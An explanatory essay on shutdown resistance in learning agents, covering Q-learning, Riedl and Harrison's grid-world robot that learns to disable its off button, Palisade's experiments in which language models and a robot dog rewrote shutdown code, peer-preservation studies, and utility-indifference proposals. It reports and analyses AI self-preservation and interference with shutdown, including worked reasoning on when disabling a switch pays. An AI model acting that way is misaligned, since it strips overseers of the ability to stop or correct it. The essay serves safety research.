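# Keeping learning robots under human control: proposals of 2015 to 2017 and what they assume the robot has learned

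## What a learning robot learns, and why it might resist being stopped

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Engineers use it when they can define success but can't specify how to achieve it, as with playing backgammon or teaching a machine to walk. A robot that learns this way keeps changing its behaviour with experience, which complicates the job of its operator, the person who supervises it and may need to halt it or take it over. If being halted reduces the robot's reward, the robot may learn by the same trial and error to avoid halts. Between about 2015 and 2017, several groups of researchers proposed ways to prevent this. They mostly used "robot" or "agent" for any autonomous system, including software, and "off switch" or "big red button" for whatever device the operator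 uses to stop it.

### Learning from reward

Suppose a warehouse robot fetches boxes from shelves and carries them to a packing table. At each time step it is in some state, which it registers as a short description, such as "in the main aisle, carrying a box, battery high". It picks an action, such as driving forward, lifting or waiting, then receives a number called the reward and enters a new state. The engineers choose the reward, say 10 for every box the robot puts on the table and 0 for everything else. In simple systems they also choose the state representation, which is the list of facts a description can contain. If the list has no entry for where the operator is standing, the robot cannot learn to act differently when she comes near, unless another entry changes at the same time.

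A policy is the rule that determines which action the robot takes in each state. The best policy brings the most reward in the long run, with later rewards counting for less. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) multiply a reward that lies s steps ahead by γ^s, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the 10 points for a box that reaches the table in ten steps are worth about 3.5 points now.

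To find a good policy the robot can estimate Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the total discounted reward that the robot expects if it takes that action there and acts as well as it can afterwards. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in his doctoral thesis, keeps a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action, and corrects one entry after every step:

Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q_old(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_b Q_old(s′, b) ]

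Here s is the state the robot was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it ended up in. The square brackets contain the new evidence, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action b available in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards that evidence.

Suppose the robot is in the main aisle with a box, and its Q-value for driving forward there is 4. It drives forward, gets no reward, and arrives at the table, where the best action, putting the box down, has a Q-value of 10. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the new evidence is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the entry moves to 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5. The value of driving forward rose because it led to the table, and on later trips the rise will spread back to the actions that brought the robot into the aisle.

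A robot that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never find out about the others, so it has to explore. A common method, used in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), is to act at random with a small probability ε and otherwise take the action with the highest Q-value. Watkins and Dayan proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 if the rewards stay within bounds, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often. Their proof does not extend to systems that store their estimates in a neural network instead of a table. Google DeepMind used such a system to reach expert human level at Atari games, according to Royal Holloway's account of the method's history.

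How the update values the robot's next situation matters a good deal for interruptions. Q-learning values the packing table by the best action there, even if the robot then does something else. Singh et al. call such a method off-policy because it can learn from hypothetical actions, whereas an on-policy method learns only from what the robot did. Sarsa, the usual on-policy counterpart, uses the action the robot actually takes next instead of the best one. If the robot, while exploring, turned away from the table with the box still in its gripper, and that action had a Q-value of 2, Sarsa would move the aisle entry from 4 to 2.9, while Q-learning would still move it to 6.5.

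### Four things the robot may have learned

After a few weeks in the warehouse, the robot may have gained four kinds of knowledge, and the debate over off switches gets confused when people don't distinguish between them.

The robot can tell, for example, a full gripper from an empty one, or the main aisle from the back route. It has also learned which actions lead to reward, and stores this as Q-values or a policy. A robot that has learned only this much is model-free. Watkins and Dayan describe Q-learning, a model-free method, as a way to act optimally without building a map of the domain. A model-based robot has also learned what its actions will cause, for instance that the main aisle leads to the table on nineteen trips out of twenty and to a jam on the other. It can therefore judge a sequence of actions it has never carried out. The robot may also have learned something about what people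 want, for example, that the operator reaches for the switch when a box is about to fall on somebody.

A robot can learn some of these four things about its off switch without learning the others. It may register whether someone has pressed the switch but not know what follows from a press. It may have low Q-values for the places where people tend to press the switch, yet be unable to predict a single press. Or it may predict every press correctly but be wrong about the reason. Saying that a robot "understands" its off switch means that it has learned at least one of the four, and implies nothing about consciousness or fear.

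The proposals differ mainly in the kind of knowledge they rely on. Compensating a robot for a shutdown requires an estimate of how much reward it will lose. Keeping interruptions out of its learning concerns which actions it learns to expect reward from. Moving the robot into a simulation while the operator has the controls works only as long as the robot cannot tell the simulation from the warehouse. A robot that is unsure what people want will defer to them only if its beliefs about them are correct. A trained filter that blocks dangerous actions works only as well as it can distinguish them from safe ones.

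### The argument for resistance

The case that a learning robot will resist being stopped has four premises:

1. The robot takes the actions from which it expects the most reward over time.
2. A stop would lower that reward.
3. Some action open to the robot would prevent the stop, or make it less likely, and would cost less than the stop.
4. The robot can discover that action and what it is worth.

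Each of these four conditions can fail, but if they all hold, the robot will take the action that prevents it from being stopped, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

The assumption that the robot maximises expected reward is an idealisation. The convergence proof applies only in the limit of infinite experience, and a robot halfway through training still does many things that don't increase its reward. Some of these mistakes don't undermine the argument, because the robot needs to be roughly right only in situations where it might soon be stopped.

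Whether a stop lowers reward depends on how the engineers set the reward. It does for the warehouse robot. But engineers also train robots to hurry by subtracting a point for every step until the job is done. If switching off such a robot ends the count, it loses fewer points, so it has a reason to get itself switched off unless the bonus for finishing is large enough.

Whether a robot gains by disabling its off switch depends partly on how soon it would otherwise be shut down. Suppose a robot earns 1 point at every working step, so that with γ at 0.9 working forever is worth 10 points, and suppose disabling the switch takes two steps that earn nothing. If the operator will shut it down for good after two more steps, continuing to work brings 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points, while disabling the switch brings 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. If the shutdown is twenty steps away, continuing to work brings about 8.8 points,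 more than the 8.1 from disabling the switch at once. (A robot that could foresee the shutdown would do best to work for eighteen steps and then disable the switch, for about 9.7.) The robot loses less from an interruption, after which it resumes work, than from a shutdown. A one-step pause loses it 1 point, so spending two steps to avoid the pause is not worthwhile unless the robot expects many such pauses. If the only switch is a breaker in a locked room that the robot can neither reach nor influence, it has no way to prevent being stopped.

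How a robot discovers that it can disable its switch depends on how it learns. A model-based robot may infer from its predictions that a disabled switch means more deliveries, without ever having touched the switch. A model-free robot has to find the action by exploring. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy if the robot tries every action in every state, and that includes anything it can do to its own switch. A model-free robot may also learn to avoid being switched off without touching the switch. Suppose the operator switches the robot off in the main aisle, and the software records that driving forward earned a reward of 0 and led to a state from which no reward ever comes. The Q-value for driving forward there drops from 6.5 to 3.25. If the back route has a Q-value of 5, the robot will now take that route, where the operator happens not to be standing. Whether a shutdown changes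 the Q-values in this way depends on the algorithm and on what the engineers let it record.

Learning programs do find such exits on their own. The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over?* (2016) describes a Tetris-playing program from 2013 that learned to pause the game indefinitely to avoid losing. Pausing helped that program's score, whereas a halt would hurt the warehouse robot's, but both systems can learn to exploit the control that stops their activity.

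### A survival drive, or just a goal?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea of controlling machines by switching them off to a 1951 radio address, in which Alan Turing spoke of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". It then reports a disagreement over whether that would be easy. It cites Del Prado (2015) for the view that a machine has no reason to resist unless someone programs it with an incentive for self-preservation. It attributes the opposing view, that any goal gives a machine a reason to resist, to Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the paper, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro.

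*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot built to win at chess. Roboticists tell nervous onlookers that they can always unplug it, but Omohundro replies that the robot would win no games if it were unplugged. That future scores very low on the robot's utility function, the rule that gives every outcome a number for the robot to maximise, so preventing the unplugging becomes a subgoal. Russell puts it more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In the Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?*, the coffee robot disables its off switch as a precaution against anything interfering with the errand.

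Omohundro called self-protection a "drive", which may have invited misunderstanding. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) uses the word to mean a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, not an instinct. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) lists some of the objections that followed: that the idea is anthropomorphic, that it holds only for evolved systems, or that it holds only for emotional ones. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* repeats the objection about evolution and adds that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control, so they need not develop ambitions of their own.

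The objection about evolution does not apply, because none of the four premises is about how the robot got its goal. The point about proper design is better, but it hardly contradicts Omohundro, who claims only that robots resist by default. The proposals are attempts to work out what proper design would consist of.

Other parts of Omohundro's argument are easier to doubt. He concludes that the chess robot will become a killer if the roboticist persists, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder. That requires a robot able to model a person and plan against him, which is far more than most learning systems of the time could do. He also sets aside exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, as "perverse" and irrelevant to most real systems. The robot penalized for each step is also an exception, and its goal is not perverse. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who are sympathetic,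 find Omohundro's arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical" in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. That seems fair, since the argument shows only what follows if a robot meets certain conditions, and whether a given robot meets them is an empirical question.

### The proposals, and the "kill switch"

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong published *Corrigibility*, named after the property of an agent that helps its makers correct or replace it and does not work against them. In June 2016 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California announced *Safely Interruptible Agents*, in which Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong, then at Oxford, looked for agents that would not learn to prevent or seek interruptions. The off-switch game, a small model of a robot that is unsure what its operator wants,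 dates from the same year. In 2017 El Mhamdi and colleagues extended interruptibility to several robots that learn side by side, and other researchers proposed the simulation and the trained filter.

Only Orseau and Armstrong's paper drew much newspaper coverage, which presented it as a story about a kill switch. The Christian Science Monitor ran the headline "We'll need an AI kill switch" and quoted an industry analyst, Patrick Moorhead, comparing the device to a car's brakes. In *What if robots decide they want to take control?*, the World Economic Forum said that DeepMind had made sure people could pull the plug. El Mhamdi and colleagues called such descriptions misleading because installing a kill switch is not technically difficult. The difficulty is training a robot that does not learn to avoid being switched off.

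The actual concern appears further down in the same articles. Orseau explained in an email, which the World Economic Forum's article quotes, that an agent which expects a reward "but can predict it's going to be shut down" will try to resist. A robot can predict a shutdown only if something in its state representation changes beforehand.

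## What a robot must represent before it can resist

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, built a simulated world small enough that one can list everything the robot perceives in it. In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) used this world to test their remedy, in which the robot continues in a simulation while the operator is in control. Their runs without the remedy show what a robot must perceive and experience before it learns to disable its switch.

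### The robot, the button and the operator

The robot moves on a floor of square cells. The blue cell is the goal, and standing on it represents doing a job such as stacking boxes. A red cell holds the button. A simulated operator follows a route across the red cell, taking one step for every five of the robot's. When she reaches the red cell, she presses the button, and remote control drives the robot away from the goal in a random direction. The robot regains control once she moves on. It earns 10 points for each step it spends on the goal cell and loses 1 for each step anywhere else.

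The robot can move in four directions, carry out its task on the goal cell, or take an action called "disable", which works only on the red cell and prevents the operator from interrupting the robot afterwards. The project page for the demonstration gives the robot's state as six entries, none of which describes what the button does. They are two coordinates each for the positions of the robot and the operator, one entry for whether the button is disabled, and one for whether it is pressed.

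Riedl and Harrison trained the robot by Q-learning for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each, and compared three schedules for using the button.

| When the operator uses the button | Points per trial | Steps away from the goal | Does the robot disable the button? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | 3 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | 395 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | 5 | Yes |

The step counts can be calculated from the rewards. Spending 1,000 steps on the goal would earn 10,000 points, and each step elsewhere reduces that total by 11. The robot therefore loses few points by resisting in this world. The detour to the button takes two extra steps and loses 22 points, while the operator's 50 presses take 392 extra steps, nearly eight per press, and lose the robot more than 4,300 points.

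The robot interrupted only after training has the same six entries in its state and the same "disable" action as the robot that learns to resist. It loses far more reward than that robot, yet it never disables the button. Nobody pressed the button during its training, so disabling it wasted steps, and the Q-values still reflect that. The robot registers every press but has not learned that a press reduces its reward.

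Operators need the switch most during training, which makes it hard to solve this problem by training the robot without interruptions and then stopping its learning. Riedl and Harrison list unfinished learning among the reasons for having a switch, since a robot that is still exploring may try something dangerous to find out what happens. A robot that keeps learning at work will also eventually experience the interruptions that its training left out.

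### How Q-learning finds the detour

The entry for the disabled button doubles the size of the robot's table, because every combination of positions appears once with a working button and once with a disabled one. Each copy has its own Q-values. The goal cell is worth the same in both copies unless the operator presses the button. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing on the goal with the button disabled is worth 1,000, because the robot earns 10 points at every step forever. If the button works and interruptions take eight of every twenty steps, the same cell is worth at most about 590.

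The robot has to find this out by accident. Suppose it wanders onto the red cell while exploring and disables the button. Q-learning updates the entry for that action using the reward of −1 and the best value stored for the red cell with a disabled button. The robot has never been in that situation, so the stored value is still its initial value, say 0, and disabling the button looks like a wasted step. For the rest of the trial, though, the robot uses the copy of the table for a disabled button. It reaches the goal without anyone driving it away, and over many steps the Q-values in that copy climb towards 1,000.

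The high values then have to spread back from the goal to the neighbouring cells, then to the red cell with the button disabled, and, the next time the robot happens to disable the button, to the "disable" action itself. The moves leading to the red cell begin to gain value only after that. Once the values have settled, walking straight to the goal is worth at most about 566 from the starting cell (three steps at −1, then a goal with a working button). The detour is worth about 946 (five steps at −1, then a goal that nobody interrupts), so the robot takes it.

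Riedl and Harrison add that the discovery takes substantially longer when the button is farther from the goal. This is because the robot makes the discovery by exploring. If it explores on one step in ten and chooses evenly among its six actions, it makes any particular exploratory move about once in sixty steps. Once the robot has settled on the goal, each further step it must stray towards the button therefore makes an accidental discovery about sixty times rarer. The reward for making the discovery stays almost as high when the button is farther away.

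Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* counts Q-learning among the methods that do not learn to avoid interruptions, but only under conditions that this grid world does not meet.

### Hiding the switch and limiting the robot's powers

If a robot must perceive the button and be able to disable it before it can resist, the simplest remedies are to remove one ability or the other, and Riedl tried both. On the project page, a robot that cannot disable the button cannot avoid the loss and earns about 5,743 points. One that cannot perceive the button loses less, earning about 7,327, but it is unclear from the totals whether it sometimes disables the button or just spends its time in better places. These runs used different timings from the paper's, so their totals cannot be compared with the ones above.

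Riedl and Harrison argue that hiding the switch does not work in general. A robot with good enough sensors may infer from other observations that there is a switch. It may not need to know about the switch, since it can try locking a door or disabling the operator and discover that its runs then last longer and bring more reward.

Suppose the warehouse robot's off switch is on an office wall, and the robot's state representation has an entry for whether the office door is shut but none for the switch. When the door is shut, nobody comes out to stop the robot, so it delivers more boxes, and the Q-values for situations with a shut door rise. Pushing the door shut then gains value in the same way that "disable" did, even though the robot has learned nothing about the switch.

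The example depends on the door having its own entry in the robot's description of its situation. Without that entry, if the robot stood by the door in a situation with a value of 500, pushing the door shut would take one step, with a reward of −1, and leave the description unchanged. Q-learning would therefore value the push at −1 + 0.99 × 500 = 494, less than continuing the job. The push would lead to extra deliveries later, but Q-learning could not credit them to it. Some other learning methods score a whole run and strengthen every action in the runs that went well. A robot trained that way could learn to shut the door without representing it.

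Hiding the switch can therefore prevent a Q-learner from learning to resist, but only if the designers also hide every effect of resistance from the robot. This is feasible when the state has six entries, but when the state is a camera image, nobody can list all the differences the robot could learn to detect.

Limiting the robot's powers meets a similar problem. In the grid world, resistance is a single named action that the designer can delete, but a warehouse robot could resist using abilities it needs for its work. Riedl and Harrison mention blocking the operator's way to the switch and disabling the operator, and arms that stack boxes on a shelf can also stack them in front of a circuit breaker. Removing every action that could interfere with a stop would remove most of the robot's usefulness. Some limits, however, reduce its usefulness only slightly. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine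 Self-Preservation*, recommends restricting the tools an agent can use without supervision and building shutdown mechanisms that work whether or not the agent's reasoning leads it to accept the shutdown.

### A robot dog and a labelled button

Riedl's robot resists only after losing reward to interruptions many times. This experience is roughly necessary for a model-free robot that starts with an empty table, but a robot that arrives with knowledge from elsewhere can learn to resist interruptions before experiencing any.

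In February 2026 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported on a robot dog controlled by a language model. A language model is a neural network that its makers train first to continue text, using enormous amounts of it, and then to follow instructions and solve problems. The researchers told the model to patrol a room. It could see through the dog's camera, command its movements and access its software. The room had a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN" that, when pressed, would shut the dog down at its next action.

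When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by rewriting the shutdown code. According to Palisade Research's *Technical Report*, it did so in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot dog and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. It resisted less often when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, but still did so in some simulated trials.

With only ten trials, a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% could plausibly produce 3 in 10, so the physical and simulated results are compatible. But even a few cases refute the claim that a robot can learn to resist only by being interrupted. The model detected the press through the camera, and its training on text had given it an idea of what happens when somebody presses a button with that label, so it didn't need a Q-value learned from earlier shutdowns of the dog.

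Chin passes on Palisade's suggestion that the model may have learned to resist from training on mathematics and programming tasks. Developers reward the model mainly for reaching the right answer, so it may learn to work around whatever stands in the way. Chin points out that nobody would want an agent that gives up at the first setback, and that the same persistence becomes resistance when the agent treats its operator's command as another setback. If Palisade's suggestion is right, the model learned from obstacles other than interruptions, so removing interruptions from its training data would not have prevented the behaviour.

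The trial gives less reason to worry about robots with well-guarded switches. Palisade called it a demonstration, and the model could edit the code that was supposed to stop it. Putting that code on a separate computer would have removed this means of resistance without affecting the patrol.

### What the language models did without a body

The robot dog followed a series of experiments in which Palisade gave language models a computer to work on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the fullest of these, published by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in 2026. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to receive the next one. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer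 later problems.

Without any instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 clearly that compliance came before the current task lowered its resistance to 67%. It still resisted in 2% of runs when told that the shutdown instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

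Thorstad does not find the high initial figures surprising, because the researchers had given the models a task and, on the information the models had, a shutdown would only interrupt it. He also notes that most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model out of thirteen. This was a single study of a single task, and no model could do significant harm in it. These are serious limitations if the study is used to support the argument Thorstad is criticising, that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe because people could not switch it off. They matter less for the narrower question of whether a system can resist without having learned to from interruptions, because the behaviour of three models in one harmless task is already informative about that.

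### Unclear instructions or self-preservation?

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (summer 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe a similar test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and offer another explanation. They argue that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main job, because nobody had made clear whether the maths or the shutdown came first.

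They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting the model as compliant only if it ran the next command immediately after the warning. With no instruction about shutdown, it complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. In the other 93%, it often tried to hand in its answers early, save its work or read the shutdown script rather than sabotage the shutdown. Compliance rose to 84% when the opening instructions warned the model that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. It rose to 100% when the instructions also said that this instruction took precedence over all others and that complying meant continuing to run the command.

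Rajamanoharan and Nanda then told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one, and it still complied every time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also never tried to avoid shutdown under either version of the clarified instructions, in 500 runs each. When the researchers went back to the unclarified instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had handed in its answers, all three models complied in every run.

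The last experiment is the most informative because it removes one of the four premises of the argument for resistance. Once the model has finished the maths, stopping it no longer interferes with its task. A model with a strong drive to survive for its own sake should still have resisted at least occasionally, so the result is good evidence against such a drive in these models. But it is also what Omohundro and Russell would predict of a machine that has finished its task.

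Readers made much the same point in the comments below the post. One wrote that resisting a stop in order to finish a task is what people had worried about, and that instructions which suppress it in one situation do not remove the reasoning behind it. A member of the team replied that a model may work out that a stop would block its current task, or training may have given it a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. He thought the experiment gave evidence only of the first, which worried him less as long as people could override it with a one-sentence instruction.

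The instructions were also probably clearer than the post's title suggests. In the 84% condition, the model had been told in advance to allow the shutdown, yet in some runs it still renamed the shutdown script or tried to make it unusable. Another reader compared this to a pupil who hides her pen after a teacher has told her to hand it over if asked. The team preferred to compare it to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and the player wonders whether this is part of the puzzle. Gemini's written reasoning gives the escape-room comparison some support. In runs where it did not comply, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge 33% of the time without the advance warning and 89% of the time with it. Gemini itself classified the reasoning, though people checked a sample.

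The two groups' results conflict less than the titles of their papers suggest. Both found that clearer instructions greatly reduce resistance. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in their set-up than their own prompt did, and took this as further evidence that small differences in wording matter. One difference may be that their prompt both ranked the shutdown above the task and told the model how to comply. Some runs had counted as failures only because the model thought the way to accept a shutdown was to do nothing. The results don't show how much of the rise from 84% to 100% came from the ranking and how much from the explanation.

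The reply also does not address all of Palisade's evidence. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4, the model that resisted most under clear instructions, and o3's resistance had already fallen to 2% in Palisade's experiment when the user's message told it to comply. Observing no resistance in 1,000 trials rules out a rate above roughly 0.3%, but only for that model and that wording. Rajamanoharan and Nanda do not claim that their instructions would work in other settings, and they leave open the possibility of a mild preference for self-preservation that this test is too noisy to measure.

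Palisade's later experiments suggest a preference of this kind. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports that models resisted more often when told that after a shutdown "you will never run again". Gemini complied even when it was about to be wiped, but its instructions had settled the matter in advance. A weak preference might visibly affect what a model does only when its instructions leave room for choice. Palisade said that it had no robust explanation for the resistance. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* covers an article in The Conversation by the psychologist Peter J. Marshall, who also regards the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions as an open question.

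The robot dog experiment does not settle which explanation is right either. Shutdown interrupted the dog's patrol, so it faced the same conflict between task and shutdown as the models solving maths problems. Explicit permission to shut down reduced the dog's resistance but did not end it, and the advance warning had the same effect on Gemini. Testing DeepMind's explanation on the dog would require telling it that shutdown takes priority over the patrol and how to comply, and also pressing the button after the patrol is over.

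### Later tests

In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, repeated the computer experiment with Palisade's own code. With a standing instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000. The small sample could account for the difference. With prompts modelled on DeepMind's, o4-mini never resisted in another 100 runs, though its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 3%. This confirms both groups' findings for one model, on Palisade's more lenient measure. It doesn't bear on the disputed case of Grok 4, and nobody appears to have repeated the robot-dog trial in a comparable way.

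Other researchers have since tested whether models interfere with another system's shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that every model tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted in some way to protect another model without being given that goal. Some disabled shutdown processes by changing system settings. In September 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff reported tests of seventeen models, summarised in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. Agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% in control experiments.

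Both studies took place in controlled settings, and neither shows that a model would defeat a switch outside its reach. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a system resists only because being stopped would interrupt its own assigned task. If a model will protect another model without being asked to, giving it clear instructions about its own shutdown or compensating it for lost reward may not be enough to prevent resistance.

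## Compensating the robot for being shut down

A robot that maximises expected reward resists shutdown because it expects to lose reward. The earliest of the proposals compensates the robot for this loss, so that it expects the same utility whether or not the operator stops it. Stuart Armstrong called this utility indifference. *Proper value learning through indifference* compares this to paying someone to accept a change, except that designers can compensate an agent they built with a number in its utility function instead of money.

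### Indifference to one event

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. An AI that knew about the explosives would first take control of the detonator or the person. But if it valued being blown up as highly as succeeding, it would have no reason to do this, since a plan without that step is simpler and less likely to fail.

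The designers don't need to know what the AI wants. They choose a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that will almost certainly set off the explosives, and adjust the AI's utility function so that both results have the same expected utility. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes the same design for an off switch. Pressing the button sends a signal along a wire, where a random event very rarely blocks it. The designers give the outcomes in which the signal gets through the same expected utility as those in which it is blocked.

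An indifferent robot can predict accurately that someone will press the button, but it has nothing to gain by preventing it. Armstrong rejected the alternative of making the robot believe that nobody will ever press the button, because that condition is hard to define in basic terms and because false beliefs could have unpredictable effects in a very capable machine.

Armstrong also applied the method to changes to the robot's goal. When the operator replaces one utility function with another, the robot receives the utility it expected under the old function and loses what it expects under the new one. It therefore pursues the old goal until the change and the new goal afterwards, without trying to block or speed up the change.

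### What the 2015 paper asked for

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted more than a robot that leaves its off switch alone. They required a corrigible agent to do at least four things:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as off switches, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
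4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other agents, which must also be corrigible.

They then turned to shutdown alone, as a small model of the larger problem, and looked for a utility function with five properties. The robot should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent a press or to cause one. It should build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

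An alternative is to penalise the robot for lying or for guarding the button. Soares and colleagues expected this to fail because a robot that still gains from misleading people would search for ways to mislead them that the definition of lying doesn't cover. They compared the penalty to a refrigerating element added to a bread-burning toaster to compete with its heating coil.

### Deriving the correction

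In their model the robot acts once, observes whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal utility function U_N for its task and a shutdown utility function U_S that rewards shutting down. The combined function is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

where a is the robot's first action and f(a) is the correction. For the robot to be indifferent, both cases must have the same expected utility after any first action:

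E[U_N | no press, a] = E[U_S | press, a] + f(a)

Solving for the correction gives

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The first term gives the robot the reward it would have received if nobody had pressed the button, so it has no incentive to prevent a press. The second subtracts the reward it expects from shutting down, so it has no incentive to cause one.

The correction doesn't depend on the robot's second action, so a robot that has observed a press cannot increase it and does whatever scores best under U_S, which is to shut down. When the robot chooses its first action, the expected utility of any action a is E[U_N | no press, a], however likely a press is. The robot therefore acts as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, even though it isn't.

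### A worked example

Suppose the warehouse robot's task is worth 10 and a shutdown is worth 1. The operator will press the button with probability one half. The robot can block the button so that no press gets through, but doing so subtracts 0.5 from the value of the outcome. Without a correction, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 and blocking it is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, so the robot blocks it. The formula gives a correction of 10 − 1 = 9, which raises the value of a shutdown to 10. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10, more than the 9.5 for blocking it.

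| Correction | Leave the button alone | Block it | Make sure of a press, at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7 |
| 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 12 | 11.5 | 9.5 | 13 |

With a correction of 6 the robot still blocks the button, but with 12 it wants the operator to press it and would give up as much as 1.5 to make sure she does. Soares and colleagues considered this potentially very dangerous, because a robot that cannot reach its own button might deliberately cause harm to get someone to press it.

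The correction need not be exact if interference carries a large penalty. When blocking the button and provoking a press each carry a penalty of 0.5, any correction between 8 and 10 keeps the robot from doing either. If each penalty is only 0.01, the correction has to lie between 8.98 and 9.02. A more capable robot will usually find ways to interfere with a smaller penalty, so it needs a more accurate correction.

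### What must be true of the robot

Compensation requires the robot to have an explicit utility function that its designers can change. The language model that controlled Palisade's robot dog has no such function for anyone to open and edit. A Q-learner doesn't have one either, but engineers can imitate the correction through its rewards. In the earlier warehouse example, a shutdown halved the Q-value of 6.5 for driving forward. A reward of 6.5 at the moment of the shutdown would have kept it unchanged. (In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong took another route and treated interruptions as actions forced on the robot.)

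The robot's representation of a press must also match the real event. If the correction applies when the button's sensor registers a press, the robot is indifferent to the button but will still resist an operator who reaches for the circuit breaker. Armstrong's random event on the wire makes a press easier to define, but it covers only shutdowns triggered through that wire.

Finally, the correction must match the robot's own estimates, even when they are wrong. Suppose the engineers know that the task is worth 10 and set the correction at 9, but the robot expects 20 from it. The robot then values leaving the button alone at (20 + 10) / 2 = 15 and blocking it at 19.5, so it blocks the button. The same happens if the estimate was right at first and the robot's prospects then improve. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. The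 correction therefore has to follow the robot's expectations at every step, so in practice the robot calculates it.

Armstrong recognized this difficulty in 2010. People probably cannot sort every possible outcome into the groups his method compares. The AI would be better at it, but he thought it potentially dangerous to leave the job to a system that is also rewriting itself.

### The authors' own objections

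The correction gives the robot no reason to keep its off switch working. Suppose the button cuts the motors through a relay, and maintaining the relay reduces the robot's utility by 0.1. Whether or not somebody presses the button, the robot expects 9.9 if it maintains the relay and 10 if it doesn't, so it lets the relay decay.

Punishing the robot for failing to stop makes no difference, because the correction compensates it for everything it stands to lose after a press, including the punishment for having let the relay decay. If U_S assigned −1,000 to a robot that registers a press and keeps running, the correction would rise to 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, and a press would still be worth 10. Soares and colleagues prove that the robot will accept any loss of shutdown utility for even the smallest gain in normal utility.

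This matters more when a robot builds other machines. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a construction site. The agent won't write software that obeys the shutdown button if doing so takes slightly longer. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal led by Stuart Russell, describes an automated scientist spread over many computers that shuts down on command but leaves subagents running its laboratories.

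Armstrong had conceded that his robot might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials, and he recommended combining indifference with more active measures. The definition in Arbital's later *Utility indifference* requires the robot to want to preserve the switch, so by that standard the 2015 formula is not a solution.

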